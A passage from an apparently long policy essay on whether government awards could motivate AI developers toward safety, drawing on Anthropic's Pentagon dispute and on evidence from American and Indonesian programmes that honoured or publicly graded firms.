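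These numbers should be discounted somewhat. ChatGPT had about 60 times Claude's mobile audience, and after the first weekend its daily American users were down only 2% from the previous week. Claude was also climbing the chart before the refusal, from 124th on January 28 to somewhere in the twenties by February 22. A new feature that imports a user's history from other chatbots may also have helped. Lee's figures all end on March 3, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

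Even so, a small but lasting rise in consumer revenue would have made up for the lost contract, which was worth at most $200 million in total. Anthropic's annualised revenue in February was about $14 billion. If a fifth of that came from consumers, as it did by June, a 7% rise in consumer revenue would bring in about $200 million a year.

The contract wasn't Anthropic's only loss. A March article carried by LightSource reports that defence contractors were dropping Claude, and Anthropic showed the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Amodei (2026) was more reassuring to customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected, since it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic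 Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department took a similarly narrow view in the California case, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Both of Anthropic's accounts could be true, because a nervous contractor may drop Claude even if it is legally free to keep using it.

The evidence about staff is weaker. Defence officials suspected Amodei of writing a blog post about the dispute partly to impress Anthropic's own employees and engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The officials were hostile to Anthropic and were guessing at his motive, though the guess isn't absurd. Two weeks after the refusal, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. This took some courage, particularly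 for the OpenAI staff, whose employer had just taken over the deal. But the brief doesn't show that Anthropic hired or kept anyone because of its stand.

If a good reputation does help with hiring, it could be worth a fair amount. To take invented figures, a developer that could recruit 100 researchers for $500,000 a year less each than its rivals pay would save $50 million a year. It is less clear that a government award would create this kind of reputation. The OpenAI and Google employees sided with a company that their government had just condemned, because of what they knew about its conduct. People who work in the field can read a developer's safety reports and ask former colleagues what it is like to work there, so they would probably learn little from a ministry's opinion.

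Investors as a group continued to back Anthropic after the designation. A funding round shortly before it valued the company at about $380 billion, and the one in spring valued it at about $965 billion. Over roughly the same months, annualised revenue rose to $47 billion. The dispute may have raised or lowered the price investors paid, but growth on that scale would hide either effect.

### Which rewards are large enough

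Business customers could reward a developer like Anthropic the most. They supplied 80% of its revenue by June 2026, and more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies. On revenue of $47 billion, recognition that raised business sales by 1% would bring in about $376 million a year. ImpactAlpha reports Nixon's claim that stricter purchasing rules at large companies are turning responsible AI into a sales requirement, but gives no sales figures. The claim would fit with the fact that developers that sell mainly to businesses are more open about safety.

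These customers mostly pay for safety they will notice, such as a model that doesn't invent account balances, and developers already have a commercial motive for that work. Business demand adds the least incentive for research on behaviour that no customer will see, which is the research an award is mainly supposed to encourage.

Even a generous reward from customers would pay for only some kinds of safety work. A few hundred million dollars a year, less the cost of serving the extra customers, could support a substantial alignment team. But if Gan's model is roughly right, that amount would not persuade a developer to slow down, because in the example based on that model, each month of delay required more than $13 billion.

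The state has a better reason than any customer to pay for the rest, because it answers to the people whom a serious accident would hurt, but its contracts alone look too small to do so. Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million from the Pentagon deal in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue in February. The possible losses that Anthropic described in court were several times larger, because the designation also affected what other companies bought. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks listed also include the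 Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation. Prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong, so these warnings don't show how large the losses might be, but they do suggest that official disapproval can matter financially to a frontier developer.

Official approval could matter too if it had comparable consequences, such as access to contracts across the whole government. Developers would have to believe the approval would last. An American company that won a federal award next year for strictly limiting how its models are used would have to wonder whether another department would exclude it from contracts for keeping those limits.

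## What happened when governments honoured good performers in other industries

The fourth premise is that firms respond to recognition by changing their practices. Governments have spent decades honouring companies for good conduct, so other industries can provide some of the before-and-after evidence that the AI schemes lack. Researchers and auditors have examined four American schemes: a national award for management quality, a workplace-safety programme and two environmental programmes. All four name only good performers, unlike schemes that also publish bad grades. None of the evidence concerns AI developers, and much of it comes from factories.

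### The Baldrige award

The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award dates from 1987, and the US Commerce Department presents it to well-managed organisations of all kinds. Evaluators examine an organisation's results and the processes behind them, including leadership, strategy, customers, workforce and operations, and finish with a site visit. According to NIST (2024), the Commerce Department agency that oversees the award, winners since a 2024 redesign have had to show resilience and long-term success, with performance trends and comparisons with competitors. This is a much tougher test than a company's own statement of its achievements.

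The best-known evidence in the award's favour is Hendricks and Singhal's *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997). They followed winners of quality awards for ten years, from six years before the award to three years after it, and compared them with control firms of similar size that faced similar economic and competitive conditions. The winners did better on measures based on operating income. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes the sample as nearly 600 winners, all publicly traded and three quarters of them manufacturers.

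Hendricks and Singhal's comparison is careful, but it tests whether effective programmes of total quality management (the TQM of the title) pay, not whether awards make companies improve. They treat an award as a sign that a company runs such a programme. For the first six of the ten years, the award could affect a company only as a goal. Some companies may have improved in order to win. Others probably had good managers who would have improved the business anyway and then applied. The sample also includes prizes that the big American carmakers give their suppliers, and a supplier that works hard for its largest customer's prize probably does so to win more orders.

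Investors seem to have cared little about quality awards. Hendricks and Singhal (1996), in *Quality Awards and the Market Value of the Firm*, found that winners' share prices rose on the day of the announcement. A re-examination, *Revisiting the stock price impact of quality awards*, found that the effect for Baldrige winners was only marginally significant and depended on four companies. It found no significant effect for state awards, or for any awards in 1992–1997.

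The Wallace Company, a Houston distributor of pipes and valves, won the US Baldrige quality award in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy protection early in 1992. The award didn't certify solvency, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence against it, but the public may take an honour for one quality as a general endorsement. *A Performance Assessment of the US Baldrige Quality Award Winners* (1994) looked at the first 17 winners and found substantial improvements in their operations, which coincided with the companies' own quality programmes.

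The Baldrige award still exists, but it is smaller. It lost its federal funding and survived on cost cuts, higher revenues and money from a supporting foundation before regaining it six and a half years later. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Transition of Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*, two private bodies run most of the operations from the 2026 cycle, while the government keeps ultimate responsibility. The Baldrige Foundation's *13 Finalists to Receive Site Visits for 2026 Baldrige Award* (2026) says that every applicant now automatically becomes a finalist, because applicants have already proved themselves, for example by winning a top regional award. Since there were 13 finalists, it appears that only 13 organisations nationwide applied.

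### Fewer inspections for exemplary worksites

Since 1982, the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, have recognised worksites with exemplary safety systems and exempted them from routine inspections. Inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. To join, a site needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average and must pass a visit of about four days by three to five OSHA staff. OSHA then reviews sites in the top tier, called Star, only every three to five years.

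OSHA's main evidence that its Voluntary Protection Programs work is that members' injury rates are about 50% below the averages for their industries. But worksites need a low rate to join, so members would have low rates even if membership did nothing.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had commissioned one evaluation, from Gallup, but GAO judged its findings unreliable because only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

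GAO also doubted the accuracy of the injury rates. Among the sampled sites with usable data, 35% had reported a rate that differed from the one OSHA's reviewers noted on site. One reported zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees said that managers used the rate requirement to press them not to report injuries. This is the problem that Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, since hiding an injury is easier than preventing one and the scheme rewarded a low reported rate either way.

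Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. Five of those sites left voluntarily, OSHA put five on conditional status for a year, and three were still under investigation. The other 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal accidents. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors cited it for seven serious violations related to a death. Of all members, 12% had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. OSHA's regional offices should have acted on those rates, but headquarters did not check whether they had.

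Despite these deaths, member sites were probably safer than average, as one would expect from the entry rules. The programme covered probably a little over 500,000 workers in 2003 and more than 885,000 by the end of 2008, so 32 deaths come to roughly one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. The comparison is rough, because the industries differ and OSHA may have missed some deaths. But the programme failed to withdraw the honour when it should have.

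OSHA had a reason to be lenient, because it was trying to expand the programme and expelling members would have shrunk it. It gave each regional office a yearly target for new sites, and membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 to 2,174. In 2008 OSHA also made the injury-rate requirement easier to meet.

After GAO's report, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would address the problems and evaluate the programme. The members' association also supported GAO's recommendations. EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* quotes a more favourable GAO report from 2004, in which employers and employees at nine sites reported fewer injuries. Some of the benefits were probably real. In the 2009 report, employees credited the programme with fixing several safety problems at one site after workers had tried for years to get them corrected. The honour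 seems to have given those workers an argument that management would listen to, and an award might do the same for an AI developer's safety team.

### 33/50 and the selection effect

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Researchers have learned more from it than from the other schemes because it had a numerical goal and the law already required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they joined.

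The reward was almost purely reputational. According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, the EPA named participating companies in its reports, gave them a certificate when they joined, and gave another to those that eliminated their releases or made enormous cuts. Companies had no individual numerical targets and could drop out without penalty. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning that participants would get no relief from inspections.

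About 1,300 companies joined the EPA's 33/50 Program. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reports that they were only 17% of eligible companies but had produced 61% of the releases in 1988. By 1995, national releases had fallen by 55%, exceeding the program's goal.

How much of that fall did the programme cause? Suppose two groups of plants each released 100 tonnes in 1988. Managers in the first group started cleaning up in 1989, and when the programme opened in 1991 they joined it. Managers in the second group started later and never joined. (The figures are invented.)

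| | 1988 | 1991 | 1995 | Fall since 1988 | Fall since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that joined | 100 | 75 | 60 | 40% | 20% |
| Plants that stayed out | 100 | 95 | 76 | 24% | 20% |

Members did far better than non-members when measured from 1988, but the two groups improved at the same rate after the programme started in 1991. The whole difference therefore existed before anyone could have joined, which makes it a selection effect. Measuring from 1991 removes the effect here only because the example is simple. The managers who joined might also have gone on improving faster after 1991 because they cared more about pollution, and then even the last column would overstate the programme's effect.

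Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, took account of this problem in their study of chemical companies in 1989–1993. They first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its characteristics, so that their results would depend less on which firms were keen. Using that estimate, they found that participation was associated with lower releases. They also concluded that public recognition, along with the chance to avoid future liabilities and compliance costs, gave firms a strong incentive to join.

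Later researchers objected to the programme's 1988 baseline, which let a company join in 1991 and claim credit for reductions it had already made. Many companies had started early, partly because the government had begun to publish each plant's toxic releases and the publicity was bad. On Bi and Khanna's figures, about 15 of the 55 percentage points of reduction had been achieved by 1991. In their earlier paper, from 2007, Vidovic and Khanna covered more industries over 1991–1995 and allowed for both reductions before the programme and the general downward trend. With these changes, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared.

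Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required them to be phased out by 1996. These two made up about 14% of the 1988 releases. Their releases fell by 86% during the programme, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%, so roughly a quarter of the total decline came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, excluded both and found reductions in some industries and some kinds of release, but no significant effect in others.

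The sceptics' data also had a weakness. A company counted as a participant if even one of its plants took part, and most studies treated all its plants as participants. Bi and Khanna obtained records for individual plants and found that participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. Counting the other four-fifths as participants would make a real effect hard to see. With the corrected data, releases at participating plants fell at an annual rate 35% higher than elsewhere. (If other plants cut 10% a year, for instance, participants cut 13.5%.) The effect extended to the 15 chemicals outside the treaty, but it came from plants that joined in the first year. Later joiners did no better than plants that stayed out, and may have benefited from the programme's reputation without doing much.

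Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper also used plant-level records and found no effect. The difference lies in the comparison group. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, they compared those that made their own commitment with those that didn't. Bi and Khanna's comparison also included plants whose parents had not joined.

In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna chose their sample to remove the reward, since the parent company got its certificate whichever plant did the work. Their result therefore shows that a plant's promise achieves little when the plant gains nothing from it. This is limited evidence about honours, because a company that wanted the certificate might have cleaned up all its plants, including those that signed nothing, and the comparison would have missed that improvement.

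A successful scheme might also look like a failure. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) argues that such programmes work partly by spreading cheap methods of cutting pollution, which outsiders soon learn too. After the early years, members and non-members may perform equally well because both have improved. This could be true of 33/50, but the same argument could excuse any scheme with disappointing results, so it needs evidence that the methods did spread.

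The 33/50 program probably caused some extra reductions, though these were far smaller than the headline 55%. They probably came mostly from the large polluters that the EPA invited first, which had the most to lose from bad publicity.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017), a newer evaluation, examines how firms made their reductions. It tracks about 12,000 plants up to 2013. To deal with selection, the researchers used the EPA's first invitations, which went to the 600 companies with the largest releases. An invitation made a company more likely to join, and it depended on past emissions, which the researchers could control for, rather than on how keen the managers were.

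During the programme, plants of participating companies were more likely to adopt nearly every kind of pollution control, by between 9% and 35% depending on the method. But the effect was strongest for treating waste after producing it, which the EPA ranked last, after prevention and recycling. After 1995, only methods for handling existing waste remained more common among participants. The EPA preferred prevention but counted every tonne equally, however a company got rid of it, and this apparently influenced companies' choices. An AI developer could face a similar choice between training a model not to misbehave and adding a filter that catches some of the misbehaviour. An honour based only on the number of harmful outputs would not distinguish between the two.

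Companies may take a voluntary programme more seriously when a regulator already has power over the emissions it targets. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) examined Ohio's Tox-Minus initiative and found that participants cut emissions subject to the federal Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-participants did.

### Performance Track and the extroverts

In 2000 the EPA started a more ambitious programme, Performance Track, modelled on OSHA's. A site had to have a formal system for managing its environmental effects, a good legal record, a plan for talking to its neighbours, and usually four commitments to go beyond what the law required. The application was 29 pages long, but the EPA never defined how ambitious a commitment had to be. Members got publicity, a plaque, a flag, a low priority for routine inspections and somewhat less paperwork.

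The practical benefits were small. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) calculates from the EPA's own estimates that the special treatment saved a site about $1,350 a year. In a survey of members, regulatory benefits came last among twelve possible reasons for joining. Yet 783 sites joined over the programme's life. This is decent evidence for part of the first premise, because these sites put real effort into getting an honour that saved them very little money.

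It is much harder to show that Performance Track members became cleaner. The EPA added up the savings members reported, such as 2.87 billion gallons of water, and credited the programme with the total without showing what would have happened otherwise. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, found no clear plans connecting the programme's activities with its goals. Only two of the 30 members it assessed had met all their commitments, though this count leaves out any site that met most of them, such as three difficult ones out of four. In a second sample of 40 members, most had lower toxic releases than their sector's average, but some did worse.

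To find out what set members apart, Coglianese and Nash then studied five members alongside five similar non-members and ran a larger survey of both groups. They found no evidence that members performed better environmentally than comparable sites. *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* describes members as "extroverted", meaning that they valued government recognition and liked to engage with officials and local communities. A recognition scheme for AI would probably attract the same type. A developer with a large policy team that likes making public statements would apply early, while one that tests thoroughly but doesn't seek publicity might not apply.

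The two authors also explain why such programmes stay small. An agency that offers larger rewards has to demand more proof, which puts applicants off, but if it asks for little proof, it can't justify much of a reward.

Performance Track closed in 2009, soon after a change of administration. The new head of the EPA, Lisa Jackson, said it had been "developed in a different era". A few months earlier, she had called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Some officials also thought that the staff who arranged special benefits for a few hundred sites would be more useful in regulation. Former members could keep displaying their certificates for past achievement but could no longer call themselves members. An honour that a new appointee can abolish within months must be worth less to a company deciding whether to spend years earning it.

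Opinions of the programme still differ. In The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, Coglianese and Nash write that it "never achieved any demonstrable success". RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (2010) calls its success mixed and advises the EPA to keep looking for new approaches. Both assessments could be right, because nobody designed the programme so that its effects could be measured, and it could have had a modest effect that nobody could demonstrate.

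### What winning does to winners and losers

An award may also change how winners behave afterwards, sometimes for the worse. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) compared American chief executives who won prestigious awards, mostly from the business press, with executives who had looked equally likely to win but didn't. After the award, the winners' companies performed worse than before and worse than the comparison group. The winners were nevertheless paid more, and they spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. The effects were strongest in companies with weak corporate governance.

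Magazines gave these honours to individuals for business success, so they provide no direct evidence about safety. An award could still distract the chief executive of an AI company, who might become the public face of responsible development and spend the following year at conferences. A strong board would help if Malmendier and Tate's result carries over to AI companies.

Awards also affect the people who lose. Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017), in *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, found that after a chief executive won such an award, competing executives bought more companies than before, particularly those who had stood a good chance of winning themselves. Investors responded less favourably to these acquisitions than to the same executives' earlier ones. The losers did compete harder, but through large, visible deals. Nobody has tested whether the same happens in AI, but a developer that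 loses a safety award might try to regain attention with an impressive new model, which would be the opposite of what the organisers wanted.

The cleanest evidence that an honour alone can change behaviour comes from Wikipedia. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a field experiment with about 4,000 new volunteer editors of the German-language edition. Editors were chosen at random to receive a purely symbolic award, so selection could not explain the result. Recipients were about 20% more likely than non-recipients to remain active in the following month, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

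Unlike companies, the volunteer editors had no shareholders or competitors, and they could respond to the award with an evening of work they already enjoyed. They also didn't know the award was coming, so the experiment measures how people respond to unexpected appreciation. A government scheme for AI depends on companies working in advance for an honour they might not get. The result applies more readily to individual employees of AI developers. An award for safety researchers might persuade some of them to stay in the field, even if it had no effect on their employers' release dates.

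### How much carries over to a handful of frontier developers

The limited reach of these schemes would be less of a problem in AI. Performance Track had little effect on national pollution partly because it reached so few of the country's factories. A scheme for frontier developers would need to reach only a handful of companies, and officials could write demanding criteria without worrying about thousands of small applicants. But each refusal to join would matter much more. The 33/50 programme did not need the 83% of eligible companies that stayed out, because the biggest polluters joined, whereas a frontier scheme would need the most reckless developer to take part.

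Fewer inspections would be a poor reward to copy for AI developers. OSHA oversees millions of worksites and has too few inspectors to cover them all, so it makes some sense to send them where the danger is greatest. A government with six developers to watch wouldn't need to ration inspections that way. Inspecting less would also give it less information about the companies whose mistakes could do the most damage.

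With so few developers, the scheme's effect would be nearly impossible to measure. Suppose three of six developers join, and only those three improve their safety practices. If joining and improving were unrelated, that pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. It would occur far more often if developers that were already likely to improve were also more likely to join. Researchers still disagree about the effect of 33/50, even though they had data on thousands of plants.

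Only the emissions figures from before the programme, which companies had to report by law, revealed that many members had started early. No comparable record exists for alignment effort, so a government that wanted to learn from its own scheme would have to collect the same information from every developer before announcing the honour. It would also need a measure that stays meaningful as the technology changes. A tonne of a given chemical was the same in 1995 as in 1988, but a safety test from two years ago may tell little about a current model.

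OSHA's Star sites could go three to five years between reviews. That may be tolerable for a paper mill, but a frontier AI developer releases several models in that time, and its safety team, safeguards and ownership may change.

Honouring a whole company for part of its work would cause problems in AI too. A 33/50 participant could receive a certificate even if most of its plants had made no commitments. An AI developer could likewise earn a seal by carefully testing one public model while running others internally under weaker controls.

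The spread of know-how is the most promising feature to copy. Baldrige winners commit to sharing their best practices, and Lyon and Maxwell expect useful methods to reach non-members as long as they are not commercially sensitive. Some alignment methods are not, and a way of detecting deception in one developer's model may work on a competitor's. A scheme that required winners to publish such methods could make development safer even at companies that did not want the honour.

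## What happened when every firm was graded in public

The four American schemes published only favourable results, so a careless company lost nothing by staying out. In 1995, Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, selected large river polluters, graded each factory without needing the owner's consent, and gave newspapers both the good and bad grades. Researchers have pollution readings for graded and ungraded factories from before and after the launch, which is better evidence than exists for most honours. None of it concerns AI developers.

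### Indonesia's five colours

By a 1994 estimate, industry produced a quarter to half of the pollution in Java's rivers. García, Afsah and Sterner (2008) report in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* that the authorities had never imposed a fine and had lost 90% of their environmental and health cases in court. With few alternatives, BAPEDAL introduced the Program for Pollution Control Evaluation and Rating (PROPER), a public rating that cost about $200,000 a year and used publicity in place of enforcement.

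BAPEDAL gave each factory one of five colours. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) is the source of the counts below, which cover the 168 plants that BAPEDAL graded in all four of these rounds.

| Colour | Meaning | June 1995 | Dec 1995 | July 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Under 5% of the legal pollution limit, with clean technology and little waste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
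| Green | At most half the legal limit, with good maintenance and reporting | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Blue | Within the legal limit, with fairly regular reporting | 55 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Red | Some effort, but over the limit | 103 | 95 | 77 | 91 |
| Black | Virtually no effort | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

BAPEDAL's staff thought that raw readings would confuse the public and that a pass-or-fail grade would be unfair to plants that barely exceeded the limit.

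The agency also warned plants before publishing their colours. In June 1995 it privately told 187 plants their colours and said it would publish updated ones in December. In the meantime it advised them on how to improve. In December it released the full results one industry at a time, so that the press would have new stories for longer. In the present version of PROPER, the full results come out together with awards for the gold and green companies, according to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*.

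The share of the 168 plants that met the legal standard rose from 35% in June 1995 to 42% in December and 52% in July 1997. This rise is weak evidence that grading worked, because plants moved in both directions. Between June and December 1995, 28 plants climbed from red or black to blue, but 17 fell from blue to red or black. A plant that happened to have a broken treatment tank in June would look better in December even if nobody had graded it.

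### Graded plants against ungraded ones

*Public disclosure of industrial pollution* (García, Sterner and Afsah, 2007) dealt with this problem by comparing graded plants with a control group of ungraded ones. An earlier version, the 2004 working paper, gives the details. The monthly readings run from June 1993 to June 1997, ending just before the Asian financial crisis. The main measure is the oxygen needed to break down the waste in a litre of a plant's water, for 76 graded and 56 ungraded plants.

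BAPEDAL had left plants out largely because it couldn't afford to grade them all, and it preferred clusters of plants that inspectors could reach cheaply. No plant in the comparison had volunteered, so the selection effect is much less of a worry than it was for the 33/50 programme. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, because BAPEDAL did not choose the plants at random.

Among plants with poor records, the grading cut pollution by about 16% starting one month after a plant joined, and by another 19% of the remainder starting at six months, for a total cut of about 32%. A second measure of pollution fell by 33%. These estimates account for each plant's usual level of pollution and the trend in its industry.

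BAPEDAL did not publish the full results for the plants that joined at the launch until the sixth month, so about half of the improvement came while the grades were still private. The managers may have feared the publication in December. They may also have learned from their private grades, since managers said in a survey that BAPEDAL's one-page checklist had made them aware of their plants' shortcomings.

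Plants with good records did not respond at first. After six months, their pollution was 26% lower on one measure and 18% lower on the other. This result disappeared in some analyses that used a shorter period, so García López and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Which plants responded, and for how long

The 2008 study tracked the colour grades of 145 plants instead of their emissions. By July 1997, eight of the nine foreign-owned plants that started red or black had moved up, compared with 29 of 76 private Indonesian plants. After allowing for starting grade, industry, size and location, García and colleagues estimate that foreign-owned plants were about 35 percentage points more likely to improve than private Indonesian ones. Nine plants is a small group, and the researchers could not tell why they responded. Foreign owners had better technology and easier credit, but lacked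 the political connections that protected local firms. Some may also have learned from the grades what their subsidiaries were doing.

Few plants with a blue grade went on to earn a higher one. Of the 47 that started at blue, five had moved up to green by July 1997 and 13 had dropped to a lower grade. A blue grade meant that a plant complied with the law, and apparently few owners wanted to pay to do more than the law required.

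PROPER collapsed in 1998 amid the financial crisis and the political upheaval it brought. By June the share of plants complying with the law had already fallen back to 45%. The government revived the scheme in 2002 and later extended it well beyond water pollution. In 2019–2020 it graded 2,038 companies, of which 88% met the required standards. The revived scheme does at least award its top grade, gold, which went to 32 companies that year. Another 125 were graded green, but four in five were blue. There is no control group for these later years, and some Indonesian campaigners say the standards are too weak.

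### Good and bad ratings from an agency with no power

PROPER was run by the state, though its regulator was weak, whereas the American firm KLD Research & Analytics had no official power. KLD rated large companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that received its environmental ratings, taking advantage of the agency's decision to widen the scope of its ratings for its own reasons. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most strongly, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. According to Chicago Booth Review (2015), poorly rated firms later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none.

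Praise from the same agency once led companies to give less to charity. In the early 1990s KLD rated companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would then give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) that the companies KLD called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from a little over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and the others did not respond. The gap between the two groups had lasted for years before the ratings began, so the generous companies were probably not just returning to normal after an unusual year.

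Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers did not want shareholders to think they were giving away profits. Financial analysts and large investors did later mark down companies with favourable ratings. Investors might also suspect an AI developer of giving away profits if it won an award for delaying a profitable model, particularly when it was about to raise money.

### One press release and its neighbours

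The best evidence on public blame comes from OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator that runs the Voluntary Protection Programs. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about workplaces it had fined $40,000 or more ($45,000 in some regions). David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called this "regulation by shaming".

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger fine. Managers couldn't aim for a fine below the cutoff, because OSHA had not made the cutoff public. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector, near those fined just above the cutoff and near those fined just below it.

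OSHA did not always follow its own rule, so in the sample of workplaces within 5 kilometres, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. It also reduced the violations inspectors later found by 0.40 per visit. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each actual press release, a fall of 73% from the usual 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, and Johnson's appendix implies that the true fall could be as small as a fifth. Within 50 kilometres, the average fall was about 30%. Serious injuries also became less common.

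Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, partly because the same news reaches so many workplaces. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the figure at 40 or more. Either way, a press release costs far less than the inspections needed to match it, though OSHA must first inspect a workplace to have findings to publicise.

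The workplaces that OSHA named also seem to have improved, but the evidence is weaker. Inspectors later found fewer violations there overall, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed an accident, a complaint or a referral.

### Why blame seems to work better than praise

No study here randomly assigned praise to some firms and blame to similar ones. PROPER gave out both, but it is a poor test of honours because only four of its 168 plants were green at the start and none ever reached gold. Its "good performers" had mostly received a passing grade, so their weak response is little evidence of what a company would do to earn a gold rating.

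Part of the difference is surely that bad performers have more room to improve. A plant that has never treated its waste can make a big difference with simple changes, whereas an already clean plant may need new equipment to improve further. The quick fall in pollution at Indonesia's dirtiest plants fits this. But having room to improve isn't enough to make a firm improve. The companies that KLD did not call generous could easily have given more to charity but didn't. In Johnson's study, the neighbours on either side of the cutoff had about the same room to improve, and the ones that heard bad news about a competitor improved more.

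Firms may instead fear the regulator. BAPEDAL's record in court makes this look unlikely in Indonesia, but García López and colleagues could not rule out that firms took the grades as a sign that tougher rules were coming. They mention an earlier study that offers some support for this. Sharkey and Bromley, who also studied KLD's environmental ratings, found that even unrated firms cut their emissions as more of their peers were rated, but only in heavily regulated industries. Grades may therefore influence firms more when a regulator could act on them.

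Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use news of a fine to demand better conditions. Press releases had no measurable effect where unions were weak, although OSHA can fine an employer there just as heavily. Johnson also tested whether employers were simply learning what OSHA's inspectors were looking for. That should have reduced mainly the kinds of violation that had brought the publicised fine, but other kinds fell by the same number. Pressure from workers overlaps a little with pressure from OSHA, because about a fifth of OSHA's inspections start with a complaint, and workers in a strong union may find it easier to complain.

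Press coverage also mattered. The estimated effect of a press release was larger in places with a small local newspaper, which was more likely to print the story. In Indonesia, managers listed pressure from the news media and local communities among the main reasons bad grades worked. Plants on crowded Java, where the media were stronger, were about 20 percentage points more likely to improve in the first six months, though they had no clear lead after two years. Nabiel Makarim, who ran PROPER, believed the shame of losing face made bad publicity much more powerful than good publicity. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured whether newspapers gave bad grades more space than good ones.

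Bad publicity also gives other companies a reason to act. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described the manufacturer's violations. A safety award seems unlikely to win a supplier a new contract that quickly.

Bad grades may be more informative than good ones. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) found that companies with more environmental "concerns" in KLD's ratings went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict either. It is probably easier to establish that a company has spilled something than that it is unusually careful, and a buyer or investor who knows this will sensibly give more weight to a bad grade.

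The studies suggest that a bad grade prompts a firm to improve when it has an affordable way to do so and someone with power over it, not necessarily the government, is paying attention. An honour can also meet both conditions, but the firms that could improve most cheaply usually have no chance of winning it.

### Improving the grade and neglecting the rest

A firm under pressure to improve its grade may neglect everything else. PROPER graded plants on the concentration of pollution in the water they discharged, not the total amount, so a factory could have earned a better colour by adding clean water. García López and colleagues checked this for 44 plants that had been over the limit. The plants' water flow rose by about 10%, perhaps partly because they were producing more, but their total pollution still fell by several tons a day, so most of the improvement was real.

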